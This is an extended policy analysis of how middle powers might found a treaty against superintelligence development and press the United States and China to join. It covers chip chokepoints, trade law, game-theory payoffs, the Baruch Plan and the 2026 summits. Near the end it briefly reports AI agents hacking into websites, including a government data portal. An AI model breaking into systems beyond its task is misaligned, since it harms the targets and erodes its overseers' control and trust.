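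Training an AI model does not fit the ordinary meaning of those words. It involves no force, and the developer may not intend to harm anyone. Many lawyers would let a state act before an attack begins if it were imminent, and some governments extend that to the last chance to prevent one. Even on that broader reading, somebody has to be preparing an attack. The plan's case is therefore much stronger if a government is clearly building superintelligence to subdue others than if the fear is that a developer will lose control by accident.

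A 1981 precedent also counts against the claim. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq and said it was acting in self-defence because the reactor could have produced material for bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Drafters of an AI treaty could reply that Iraq was still years from having a weapon, whereas states might have no later chance to act against a superintelligent system. This argument might justify changing the law, but it doesn't show that current law allows such a strike.

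The treaty would not bind states outside it, so its members could not use it to change the law for everyone. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives members' duties under the Charter priority over their duties under any other treaty. The United States and China could each veto any Security Council resolution authorising force against them.

MIRI's plan contains a similar clause. *Article XII* of a draft on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book by two MIRI researchers, cites Article 51 and states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* limits this to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing it, if other methods fail. The legal objections are much the same, but MIRI expects the United States and China to lead its agreement, and they could plausibly attack a data centre in a weaker country. Middle powers, by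 contrast, would be threatening two nuclear-armed states. Their own nuclear weapons would do little to solve this, since the same group had already judged nuclear red lines on AI to be an unreliable deterrent.

The self-defence clause could still have some political value. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that states that use force have usually felt obliged to justify it legally, most often as self-defence. If dozens of governments had declared in advance that certain research threatened them, a superpower might take their warnings more seriously. But if dangerous AI research counts as an armed attack, other states could use the same argument. China could cite it to justify striking an American laboratory, or the United States a Chinese one, and the treaty is supposed to prevent such wars.

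### How much time the plan needs

The drafters think diplomatic and economic pressure could be enough if governments adopt the agreement early. They recognise that this pressure becomes less effective once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, because it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. Even complete isolation might not stop it then.

Isolation deters a superpower less as the end of the race approaches, because the superpower expects to bear the penalty for less time. Suppose it values victory at 100 and loses 10 for each year of isolation until it succeeds or fails. If it expects the race to last another six years, it will lose 60, so continuing is worthwhile only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If it expects the race to last one more year, a chance above 10 per cent is enough.

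Penalties that slowed the research would work better than ones that only made it expensive. The drafters hope the harsher economic measures would slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to build a more serious military deterrent. The drafters would be surprised if governments moved fast enough to avoid needing these measures. Reaching the threshold for entry into force would also take time. The Mine Ban Treaty took fifteen months, even though its threshold was much easier to meet.

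## What pressure could the founding states put on the United States and China?

A founding group could slow AI research in the United States and China only by withholding something the two countries need. Chips are the obvious candidate. American companies design the best chips, but they depend on machines, factories and materials in countries that might join the group.

### Machines, chips and memory

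The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. American chip designers and Taiwanese factories both depend on these machines, as ORF America's *Beyond ASML* explains. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026). Figures for the other stages are less reliable. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis, puts South Korean companies' share of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, at about 88 per cent. It puts Japan's share of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings needed to print chips, at more than 90 per cent.

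The timings in this table are rough judgements.

| Supply | Main source | When a cut would hurt | Tie to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | Taiwan | Within months | Relies on it for defence |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within months, after stocks ran out | Ally that hosts US troops |
| Photoresists | Japan | After factories used up their stocks | Ally that hosts US troops |
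| EUV machines | Netherlands | Over years, but sooner if ASML also stopped servicing | NATO ally; ASML uses American parts |

A complete halt in chip deliveries would seriously hurt AI developers. If AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of the capacity that would exist in a year has not yet been built (1 − 1/3.3 = 0.70). But developers would keep their existing chips, and could go on training models with them and finding more efficient methods. TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona, outside the founding states' control.

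Most of this leverage would work through Taiwan, because TSMC's factories would be the first to suffer if Japan stopped selling photoresists or the Netherlands stopped selling machines. If Taiwan stayed outside the treaty, the founders would therefore have to pressure Taiwan in order to pressure the United States. Admitting Taiwan would be difficult, however, because it does not belong to the United Nations and China would object to any treaty that treated it as a state. The drafters could follow the example of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which Taiwan joined as a "separate customs territory".

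Cutting supplies equally to both superpowers would also hurt the United States more than China, because export controls already keep EUV machines out of China and limit which American-designed chips it can buy. The founders could tighten the remaining sales to China of older machines, parts and memory, but Washington would probably still see a cut to both countries as help for its rival.

There is little evidence about whether such threats work. *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested empirically how far middle powers can use their control of key supplies against the leading powers. It examines the negotiations between the United States and the Netherlands, from 2022 to 2024, over ASML's sales of older lithography machines. Although the Netherlands held the chokepoint, it introduced controls in 2023 and widened them in 2024, restricting its own company's sales in the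 way the United States wanted. The Dutch had security concerns of their own, so they were not simply giving in to US pressure, but the case hardly shows a middle power constraining a superpower.

Under its foreign direct product rules, the US government also claims control over certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, including some of these machines. It can use those rules to forbid a sale, but not to make ASML sell. It could retaliate by withholding parts, but that would also stop the production of machines that American chipmakers need.

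The threat would also weaken over time. ORF Middle East concludes from China's experience that sustained investment can get around a chip chokepoint. Even a threat that is never carried out might prompt that investment, so the founders may get only one good chance to use the threat.

### Selling only to companies that pass the tests

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a milder form of pressure than an embargo. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union open their combined market only to companies that test models before release and submit to independent audits. An embargo would punish a company for its government's actions, but under this proposal a company could keep its customers by complying.

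Anthropic's revenue gives some idea of what that market is worth. It was nearly 4.6 billion dollars in 2025, and nearly two-thirds came from the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, so a little over a third came from countries other than these two.

The founders would account for only part of that third. The mixed group in the previous section produces about 34 per cent of world output, out of the 57 per cent produced outside the United States and China. If that third were divided in proportion to output, the group would account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. The true share could be higher, because companies in rich countries probably spend more on AI.

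A fast-growing company can quickly replace a fifth of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, and at that rate the company would recover the loss in about a month. If revenue only doubled each year, recovery would take about four months. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not expect its recent growth rates to continue.

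Anthropic's costs would make lost sales harder to absorb. In the second quarter of 2026, it had sales of 11.6 billion dollars and an operating profit of 974 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). If it had lost a fifth of those sales, or 2.3 billion, it would have made an operating loss unless its costs had fallen by at least 1.3 billion. It has also promised to spend about 269 billion dollars with Google, Amazon and Microsoft over the coming years, whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

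Anthropic would therefore have a strong reason to accept tests and audits, which would surely cost far less than 2.3 billion dollars a quarter. It would have much less reason to abandon its most advanced research, because it probably expects the other four-fifths of its revenue to depend on that research. The proportions may differ for OpenAI and Google, but they too would have more reason to accept a cheap demand than an expensive one.

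The founders could enforce their conditions partly through cloud companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and all three have large businesses in the likely founding states. A rule that they may offer only tested models would be easier to police than a rule applied to each contract. It would also give three powerful American companies a reason to complain to their government.

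Banning a popular AI product would also be unpopular with the founding states' own voters. Nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Consumers bring in much less money than businesses, so a ban could annoy many voters without costing Anthropic much.

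The most serious gap is that a rule about sales might not cover systems that a company keeps for itself. A laboratory could sell an older, tested model in Europe and use its best one only for AI research in California. Stopping that kind of research is the highest priority of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan. The founding states could demand an audit of the whole company before it sold anything, but the US government might then forbid its companies to cooperate.

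Chinese developers of open-weight models publish their trained models for anyone to download, and earn nothing directly from many of the users. The founders could stop local companies from hosting an untested model, but this would put little financial pressure on the developer.

Public purchasing is an easier place to begin, because a government can set safety conditions for AI in its own hospitals or power grids without banning anything for private users. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says public authorities in the European Union spend roughly 2 trillion euros a year on purchases, about 13.6 per cent of the Union's GDP, though only a small part of that is for AI. Brookings wants middle powers to use this spending to build up their own suppliers, which would also make it easier for them to refuse an untested model.

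### Data-centre sites, energy and expertise

American companies need land and electricity for data centres. Forethought suggests that middle powers offer them secure sites in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. A host government could also require inspections, because a data centre on its territory falls under its law. But Washington could restrict this exchange. According to IANS, Anthropic warned in a filing that future US export controls could limit where the company and its partners can build.

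Hosts would have little to switch off now, since only about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. They are not adding to it very fast. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", offering up to 10 billion euros of public money and hoping for at least 20 billion from private investors. The total is about 35 billion dollars, or 5 per cent of the more than 700 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may spend on all their capital projects in 2026. Brookings does not expect the first gigafactories to operate until about mid-2028. Canada and the Nordic countries could offer energy sooner, but companies could also build in countries outside the treaty.

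The founders' expertise gives them some influence, but it is difficult to withhold. One reader of Forethought's proposal suggested that Britain could take over Google DeepMind, which is still a British-registered company. But the laboratory would lose Google's money and computers, and its researchers could leave. LaForge and Orr make more practical use of expertise by proposing that governments pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and monitor incidents together. Good tests would make the market conditions more credible, and might persuade American or Chinese officials who would resent a threat.

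Some governments could try to strengthen their position before making any demands. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends that countries with suitable industries specialise in one part of the AI supply chain. But it classes this as medium- to long-term advice, and ASML took decades to reach its present position.

### What the superpowers could withhold

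The United States has more ways to retaliate, and could use most of them faster. Brookings expects that the United States might threaten to put conditions on licences for advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage governments from taking part. It could also impose tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment under Section 232, a US law that allows trade restrictions on national security grounds.

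The US government has already shown how quickly it can cut off access to a model. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. If the founding states threatened to close their market to American models, the US government could cut off their access first.

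Even the founders' attempts to become more independent rely on American companies. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. France's Mistral depends on Nvidia hardware and on money and customers from Microsoft. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge, the US Cloud Act also gives the US government legal power over data held abroad.

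The strongest threat the United States could make in response is probably to withdraw its security guarantees. Taiwan could hurt the United States badly by stopping chip exports, but it might then have to face China without American help. South Korea and Japan would run similar risks. The states with the most power over the chip supply are therefore among those least able to use it against the United States.

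China can withhold minerals. It does more than half of the world's rare-earth mining and nearly 90 per cent of the refining, according to Modern Diplomacy. HIIA (2026), a Hungarian foreign-policy institute, reports that Beijing used this position as leverage in April and October 2025 by introducing new export controls. Within weeks of the second round, China and the United States each agreed to suspend some of their recent restrictions. Control over a critical supply can evidently change a superpower's policy, at least when the country using it is strong enough to withstand the response.

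China could also reward countries that kept their markets open to it. Its open-weight models are near the frontier and cost very little, so a government that has lost access to American models could use them instead. But a founding group that required both countries' models to pass its tests might have to give up the Chinese models too.

The founding states could not quickly buy replacements for what they lost. Brookings, using Stanford HAI's estimates, puts private AI investment in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits much of the state's funding. It estimates that a serious effort by middle powers in physical and industrial AI alone would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. The most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions.

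Brookings concludes that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their place in the chip supply chain to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. It would rather both sides hold back because they need each other. That is sensible for governments that mainly want reliable supplies. A government that believes superintelligence could destroy it might still prefer the confrontation, but it would need substitutes and shared stockpiles ready beforehand.

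### Would trade law permit restrictions on non-members?

WTO rules generally forbid members from banning trade in goods with each other or treating one member's goods worse than another's. For services, which include much of the AI that companies sell over the internet, a member's duties depend more on what its government has promised. The founders' treaty could not take away the rights that the United States and China have under these rules.

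There are exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A test that applied equally to every company, domestic or foreign, would have the best chance of qualifying. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles adequately, because the United States had applied the ban unfairly. It accepted the ban in 2001, but only after the government had changed how it treated the exporting countries.

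Cutting off chips to all non-members would be harder to defend, because a company could not regain its supply by making its products safer. The founders would probably have to rely on the exception for essential security interests, which covers a "war or other emergency in international relations". A WTO panel accepted that defence from Russia in 2019, in a dispute over goods from Ukraine, but another panel rejected it in 2022 as a justification for US steel tariffs. No panel has decided whether a race to build superintelligence would count as an emergency.

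Brookings notes that the WTO's procurement agreement and European law both limit discrimination against foreign suppliers in public purchasing, but it urges governments to explore the security exceptions to those limits "aggressively".

WTO law would be a weak barrier in practice. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. The United States also restricts chip exports on security grounds, which would make it awkward for it to deny others the same argument. But the United States could retaliate without winning a case, so the founders would be unwise to count on legal protection.

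### Helping the United States instead

Forethought draws the opposite conclusion from the middle powers' position. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce as much as 99 per cent of world output. But it thinks China could still win, so the United States needs help. It argues that middle powers should provide that help and demand frontier AI in return. They should get it on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces should have comparable access.

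Access to AI models might be enough to keep these countries rich. A model creates value only when combined with factories, workers, expert knowledge and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, the owners of those other assets could keep much of the gain. Forethought also suggests that governments buy large stakes in the leading AI companies.

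This plan also needs a threat, which is that middle powers would turn to China and sell it their chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States refused them access. Forethought admits that this is far outside mainstream politics today. Taiwan would be strengthening the government that claims its territory. Later, allies would ask for "kill switches", meaning some way to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement once it no longer needed its allies.

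Both plans therefore rely on the same chips, but they would require very different concessions from the United States. It would give up little by selling AI to its allies, and its companies want the customers. To accept the treaty, it would have to give up what it may regard as the biggest prize in history. Limited leverage could be enough to get the United States to sell AI to its allies, but fall far short of getting it to accept the treaty.

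But Forethought's plan is a form of Vassal's Wager, so it fails if the developers lose control of their AI or the United States later breaks its promises. Forethought says that middle powers should demand a slowdown if they see the United States heading for total dominance, but that Washington might refuse, especially if it thought the risk of losing control was low.

Supporters of the treaty have to assume that members will stay in it despite retaliation, that the pressure will work before the race ends, that the superpowers will respond by negotiating, and that the danger justifies the sacrifices. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely has good reason to prefer Forethought's bargain, but a share of the gains is a poor reason to speed up AI development if loss of control is likely.

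Leicht also wants middle powers to turn from global governance to their national interests. According to the summary in *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, he worries that campaigners who ask their own countries to make major sacrifices will lose influence over other decisions, such as how to prepare for the effects of AI. The treaty's supporters do face this risk, but they could reduce it by starting with tests, which most voters would find easier to accept than an embargo.

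### Would restraint send the work elsewhere?

While the United States and China remain outside, strict limits in the founding states could move AI work to places that take less care. The founders would then have given up an industry without making anyone safer. This could do only limited harm, though, because the founders have little frontier work to lose. The United States and China have most of the compute and, as Leicht notes in *The Awareness Gap*, far more talent than other countries.

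If every AI chip outside the United States and China moved to those two countries, their compute would rise from 82 to 100 per cent of the world total, an increase of 22 per cent. At the recent growth rate, they would add that much in about two months without the move. More realistically, the founders might have half of the outside compute and be using a tenth of it for work that the treaty forbids. If that tenth moved to the two countries, their compute would rise by about 1 per cent, equal to a few days' growth.

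Researchers are harder to count, and a few of them can matter a great deal. The largest single loss would probably be Google DeepMind's work in London. If Britain accepted limits that stopped this work, Google could offer the researchers jobs in California. They would still work for the same company, so the move might not speed up frontier AI development much. It would also remove few legal safeguards, because the law outside the European Union rarely requires model evaluations.

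The founders' leverage could suffer more if companies build their data centres elsewhere. If a company built its next data centre in a non-member Gulf state instead of Norway, the founders' inspectors would have no access to it.

Conditions on sales avoid most of this, because a company cannot escape them by moving its laboratory. The founding states could apply those conditions first and delay limits on training until the United States or China joined. They would lose less work that way but would have less restraint of their own to offer in the negotiations.

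## Why is it hard to bring the United States and China in together?

A founding group could make AI research more expensive for the United States and China, but each would still have to decide whether to stop while the other might continue. That decision is hard even if both governments fear the technology.

### Race or stop

A simple example with invented numbers helps to show what might change a government's mind. Suppose each country can either race to build superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it wins and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, because either might win and both bear the expense. Whether one country races or both do, there is also some chance of a disaster that takes 10 points from each country.

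With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, each country loses 1 on average whenever anyone races. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| 10 per cent risk | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing, whether China stops (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of −1). The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not solve it because each country would gain by breaking its own.

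With a 30 per cent chance of disaster, the average loss is 3.

| 30 per cent risk | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Winning alone is now worth only 2, so each country prefers to stop if it is sure the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing (−1) than by stopping (−3), since the danger exists either way. So two frightened governments could keep racing because each expects the other to.

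In this example, a country always loses 2 by stopping, and it averts the disaster only if its rival stops too. If *r* is the chance of disaster and *p* the chance that the rival stops, a country should stop when 10 × *r* × *p* is greater than 2. At a risk of 10 per cent, it should not stop even if it is certain that its rival will. At 30 per cent, it must be at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will stop, and at 50 per cent, more than 40 per cent sure.

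A government could move from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game if an accident or a convincing test raised its estimate of the risk, or if the prize shrank, for example because rivals could quickly copy the winner's system. At 10 per cent risk, a penalty above 1 on any country that raced would also create an assurance game, and a penalty above 2 would make stopping the better choice whatever the rival did. Inspection helps in both games because a country that catches a cheat early can start racing again, which leaves the cheat with a payoff close to 1 instead of 4.

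But both governments have to see the risk as high. If China put it at 30 per cent and the United States at 10, the United States would race, and China, expecting this, would race too. The model also assumes that a second country joining the race adds no danger. If it added more than 20 percentage points to the risk, a country would do better to stop even if its rival kept racing.

An American lead makes the two countries' choices less alike. Suppose that when both race, the United States gets 3.5 before counting the danger and China gets 0.5. At 10 per cent risk, a joint stop is then worth only 0.5 more than racing for the United States, but 3.5 more for China. Below 5 per cent risk, the United States would prefer racing to a joint stop. China would gain less than 3.5 if stopping left it permanently behind, which is one reason the country in second place may also refuse to stop.

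### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for a joint stop is the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about nine, and the Soviet Union was working to build its own. A committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. Inspectors would not have to judge a government's intentions, because any such plant that a national government owned would break the rules.

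Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. He submitted the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its knowledge, but only once the control system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveys and inspectors while the United States kept its weapons.

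Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out controls separately. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Whichever side moved first would have been exposed for months or years, like the country in the table that stops while its rival races. The United States also tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, which is unlikely to have reassured Moscow.

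The Soviet Union also refused Baruch's demand that it give up the veto, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. Acheson thought the demand was pointless, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. On 30 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered regular inspection of declared plants, which the majority judged too weak. It vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

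Abolishing the veto, which Guerreschi blames for this failure, would probably not have saved the plan. A majority could have adopted the text but could not have made the Soviet Union admit inspectors. The dispute over who would move first was harder to settle, and many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan, since he had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945.

The United States and China are in a more equal position than countries were when only one had nuclear bombs. Both already have advanced AI developers, so neither would have to hand over a secret that only it possessed. They could also limit themselves in matching steps, which was hard to arrange then. But inspectors would have to look more closely at the work done inside a data centre than inside a uranium enrichment plant, which had few uses, because the same data centre can train a forbidden model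 or run a bank's customer service.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI each time but announced no limits on its development.

After the May meeting, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue partly revives earlier official talks, which Fudan University traces to a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden in November 2023.

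On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Four days later, just before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his government's term for AI, "exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that the Justice Department was the guardrail. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports both statements.

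Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said it was still unclear what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

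The incident channel was still not working in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The delay is not yet remarkable. The hotline between Washington and Moscow took about ten weeks to open after the two governments agreed on it in June 1963, and the AI channel reached the ten-week mark only at the start of December. But a treaty would require a great deal more of both sides than a hotline does.

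Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that both wanted minimal guardrails but that they had not discussed definitions. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated his call for human control.

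Bessent reported the most specific result in a CNBC interview on 20 November, when he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only a "major military operation" at another. The difference is large, because armies already use AI for many small decisions, such as picking out objects in drone footage.

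VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's summary mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is therefore best read as a shared attitude that either side could later describe differently.

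That same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

By early December, the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

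### Washington's position and the Senate

Trump opposes a binding AI treaty. In Shenzhen he said that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle superintelligence, VOA reported. He also called the technology "almost completely good", but said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful". In September he had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If he believes that, he is in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances from China would not be enough to make him stop racing.

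A smaller difficulty is that his government uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so officials in Washington could mistake a treaty against superintelligence for a treaty against all AI. Drafters would do better to describe the forbidden activity without using the word.

Trump leaves office in January 2029, but under the US Constitution his successor would also need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. Some earlier votes suggest how hard it is to reach two-thirds.

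| Agreement | Senate vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1999 | 48–51 | Rejected |
| New START, on nuclear weapons, 2010 | 71–26 | Approved |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, 2012 | 61–38 | Rejected |

The disabilities convention was modelled partly on existing American law, and a clear majority of the US Senate voted for it, but it fell five votes short of the required two-thirds. New START passed with votes from both Democrats and Republicans, but it limited Russia's weapons as well as America's.

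The Senate has also insisted in advance that a treaty bind rivals. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set limits for industrialised countries but not for developing ones. The protocol set limits only for industrialised countries, and President Bill Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it. Senators would very probably make the same demand about China in an AI treaty, so the Senate could block a plan in which the United States joins first and China follows, even if the president supported it.

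A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change on his own authority, but the country has since left it twice and rejoined once. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles. US law requires either a treaty or legislation for any agreement that limits the country's armaments in a militarily significant way, but it is unclear whether frontier AI would count as an armament.

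The legislative route would give the House of Representatives a vote. One member, Yassamin Ansari, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But China would have reason to doubt any American commitment that the next president could easily abandon. In the model, a weak form of approval lowers *p*, the probability China assigns to the United States actually stopping.

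Xi has no comparable hurdle at home. The Communist Party controls the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies China's treaties, so ratification is quick once the leadership wants it. But the leadership can also leave a treaty unratified indefinitely without losing a vote, as it has with the nuclear test ban treaty.

### What China asks for

China speaks much more favourably about international rules than the United States does. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes both, but MIRI campaigns for a treaty and chose hopeful examples. Xi has also urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI.

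*China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, by Ng and Chan, reports that Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that governing AI should be a global effort, and criticised American curbs on sharing technology. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains days before the Shenzhen summit, a Chinese spokesperson said that China opposed exclusive groupings in AI. A treaty founded mainly by American allies would meet the same objection unless China helped shape it.

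None of these statements includes an offer to stop or cap the training of advanced models. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit*, found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down. After Altman and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, replied at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Another speaker, Gong Ke, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Both men advise the government but do not speak for it. Their suspicion is easy to understand, because American companies that propose a slowdown while they are ahead could look as if they are protecting their lead.

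Export controls make that suspicion worse. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, China argues that American controls on semiconductors constrain its companies. If a treaty froze training at current levels and left the controls in place, China would be agreeing to the inferior position that the controls are meant to force on it. It would probably ask for access to chips in return for stopping. The United States would then have to give up a tool it values for keeping its lead before it could be confident that China had stopped.

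That lead has a mixed effect on American policy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in being ahead gives him more room to approve talks with China, but Chan also thinks that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Both judgements fit the model, in which the leader risks little by talking and gains little by stopping. So do Bessent's remarks that China was probably many years behind in chips, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

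If China caught up, the United States would have more to gain from a joint stop. The Soviet Union accepted limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after it had built about as many as the United States. But as the gap closed, the United States could also become frightened and race harder, at least until it was clear that neither side could pull ahead again.

### Could either side check the other?

Each government accuses the other of acting in bad faith. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Trump's science adviser accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. US politicians and companies also complain of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Beijing calls that charge groundless. *Despite trust deficit, US and China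 explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust as an obstacle even to the modest incident channel.

A treaty would need far more openness than the channel does. Because so many of China's chips are smuggled, the United States could not rely on trade records to learn what China has. It would want inspectors in Chinese data centres, and China would want the same in America. Chinese officials could fear that inspectors were choosing targets for an attack or for the next round of export controls, much as Soviet officials suspected that inspectors under the Baruch Plan would spy. American companies would fear the theft of their models, and each country would already suspect the other of stealing from its most valuable facilities.

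### Where the two countries' interests overlap

An uncontrolled AI system could harm both countries, and some officials on both sides appear to see this. According to a US official quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Xi's remarks in Washington reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. The Carnegie Endowment says that CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety body, has given more prominence to experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and want common international standards.

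Events in 2026 also gave the two governments a practical reason to talk. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked what would happen if agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Both countries gain from preventing that mistake even while they race, so a channel for discussing such incidents does not require either country to fear AI more than it fears the other.

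In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This limit was narrow, and neither country had to give up anything it wanted, since neither planned to let a machine decide. Stopping the most advanced AI research would require both to give up a great deal. ABC News quotes the Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps saying that the two countries' belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

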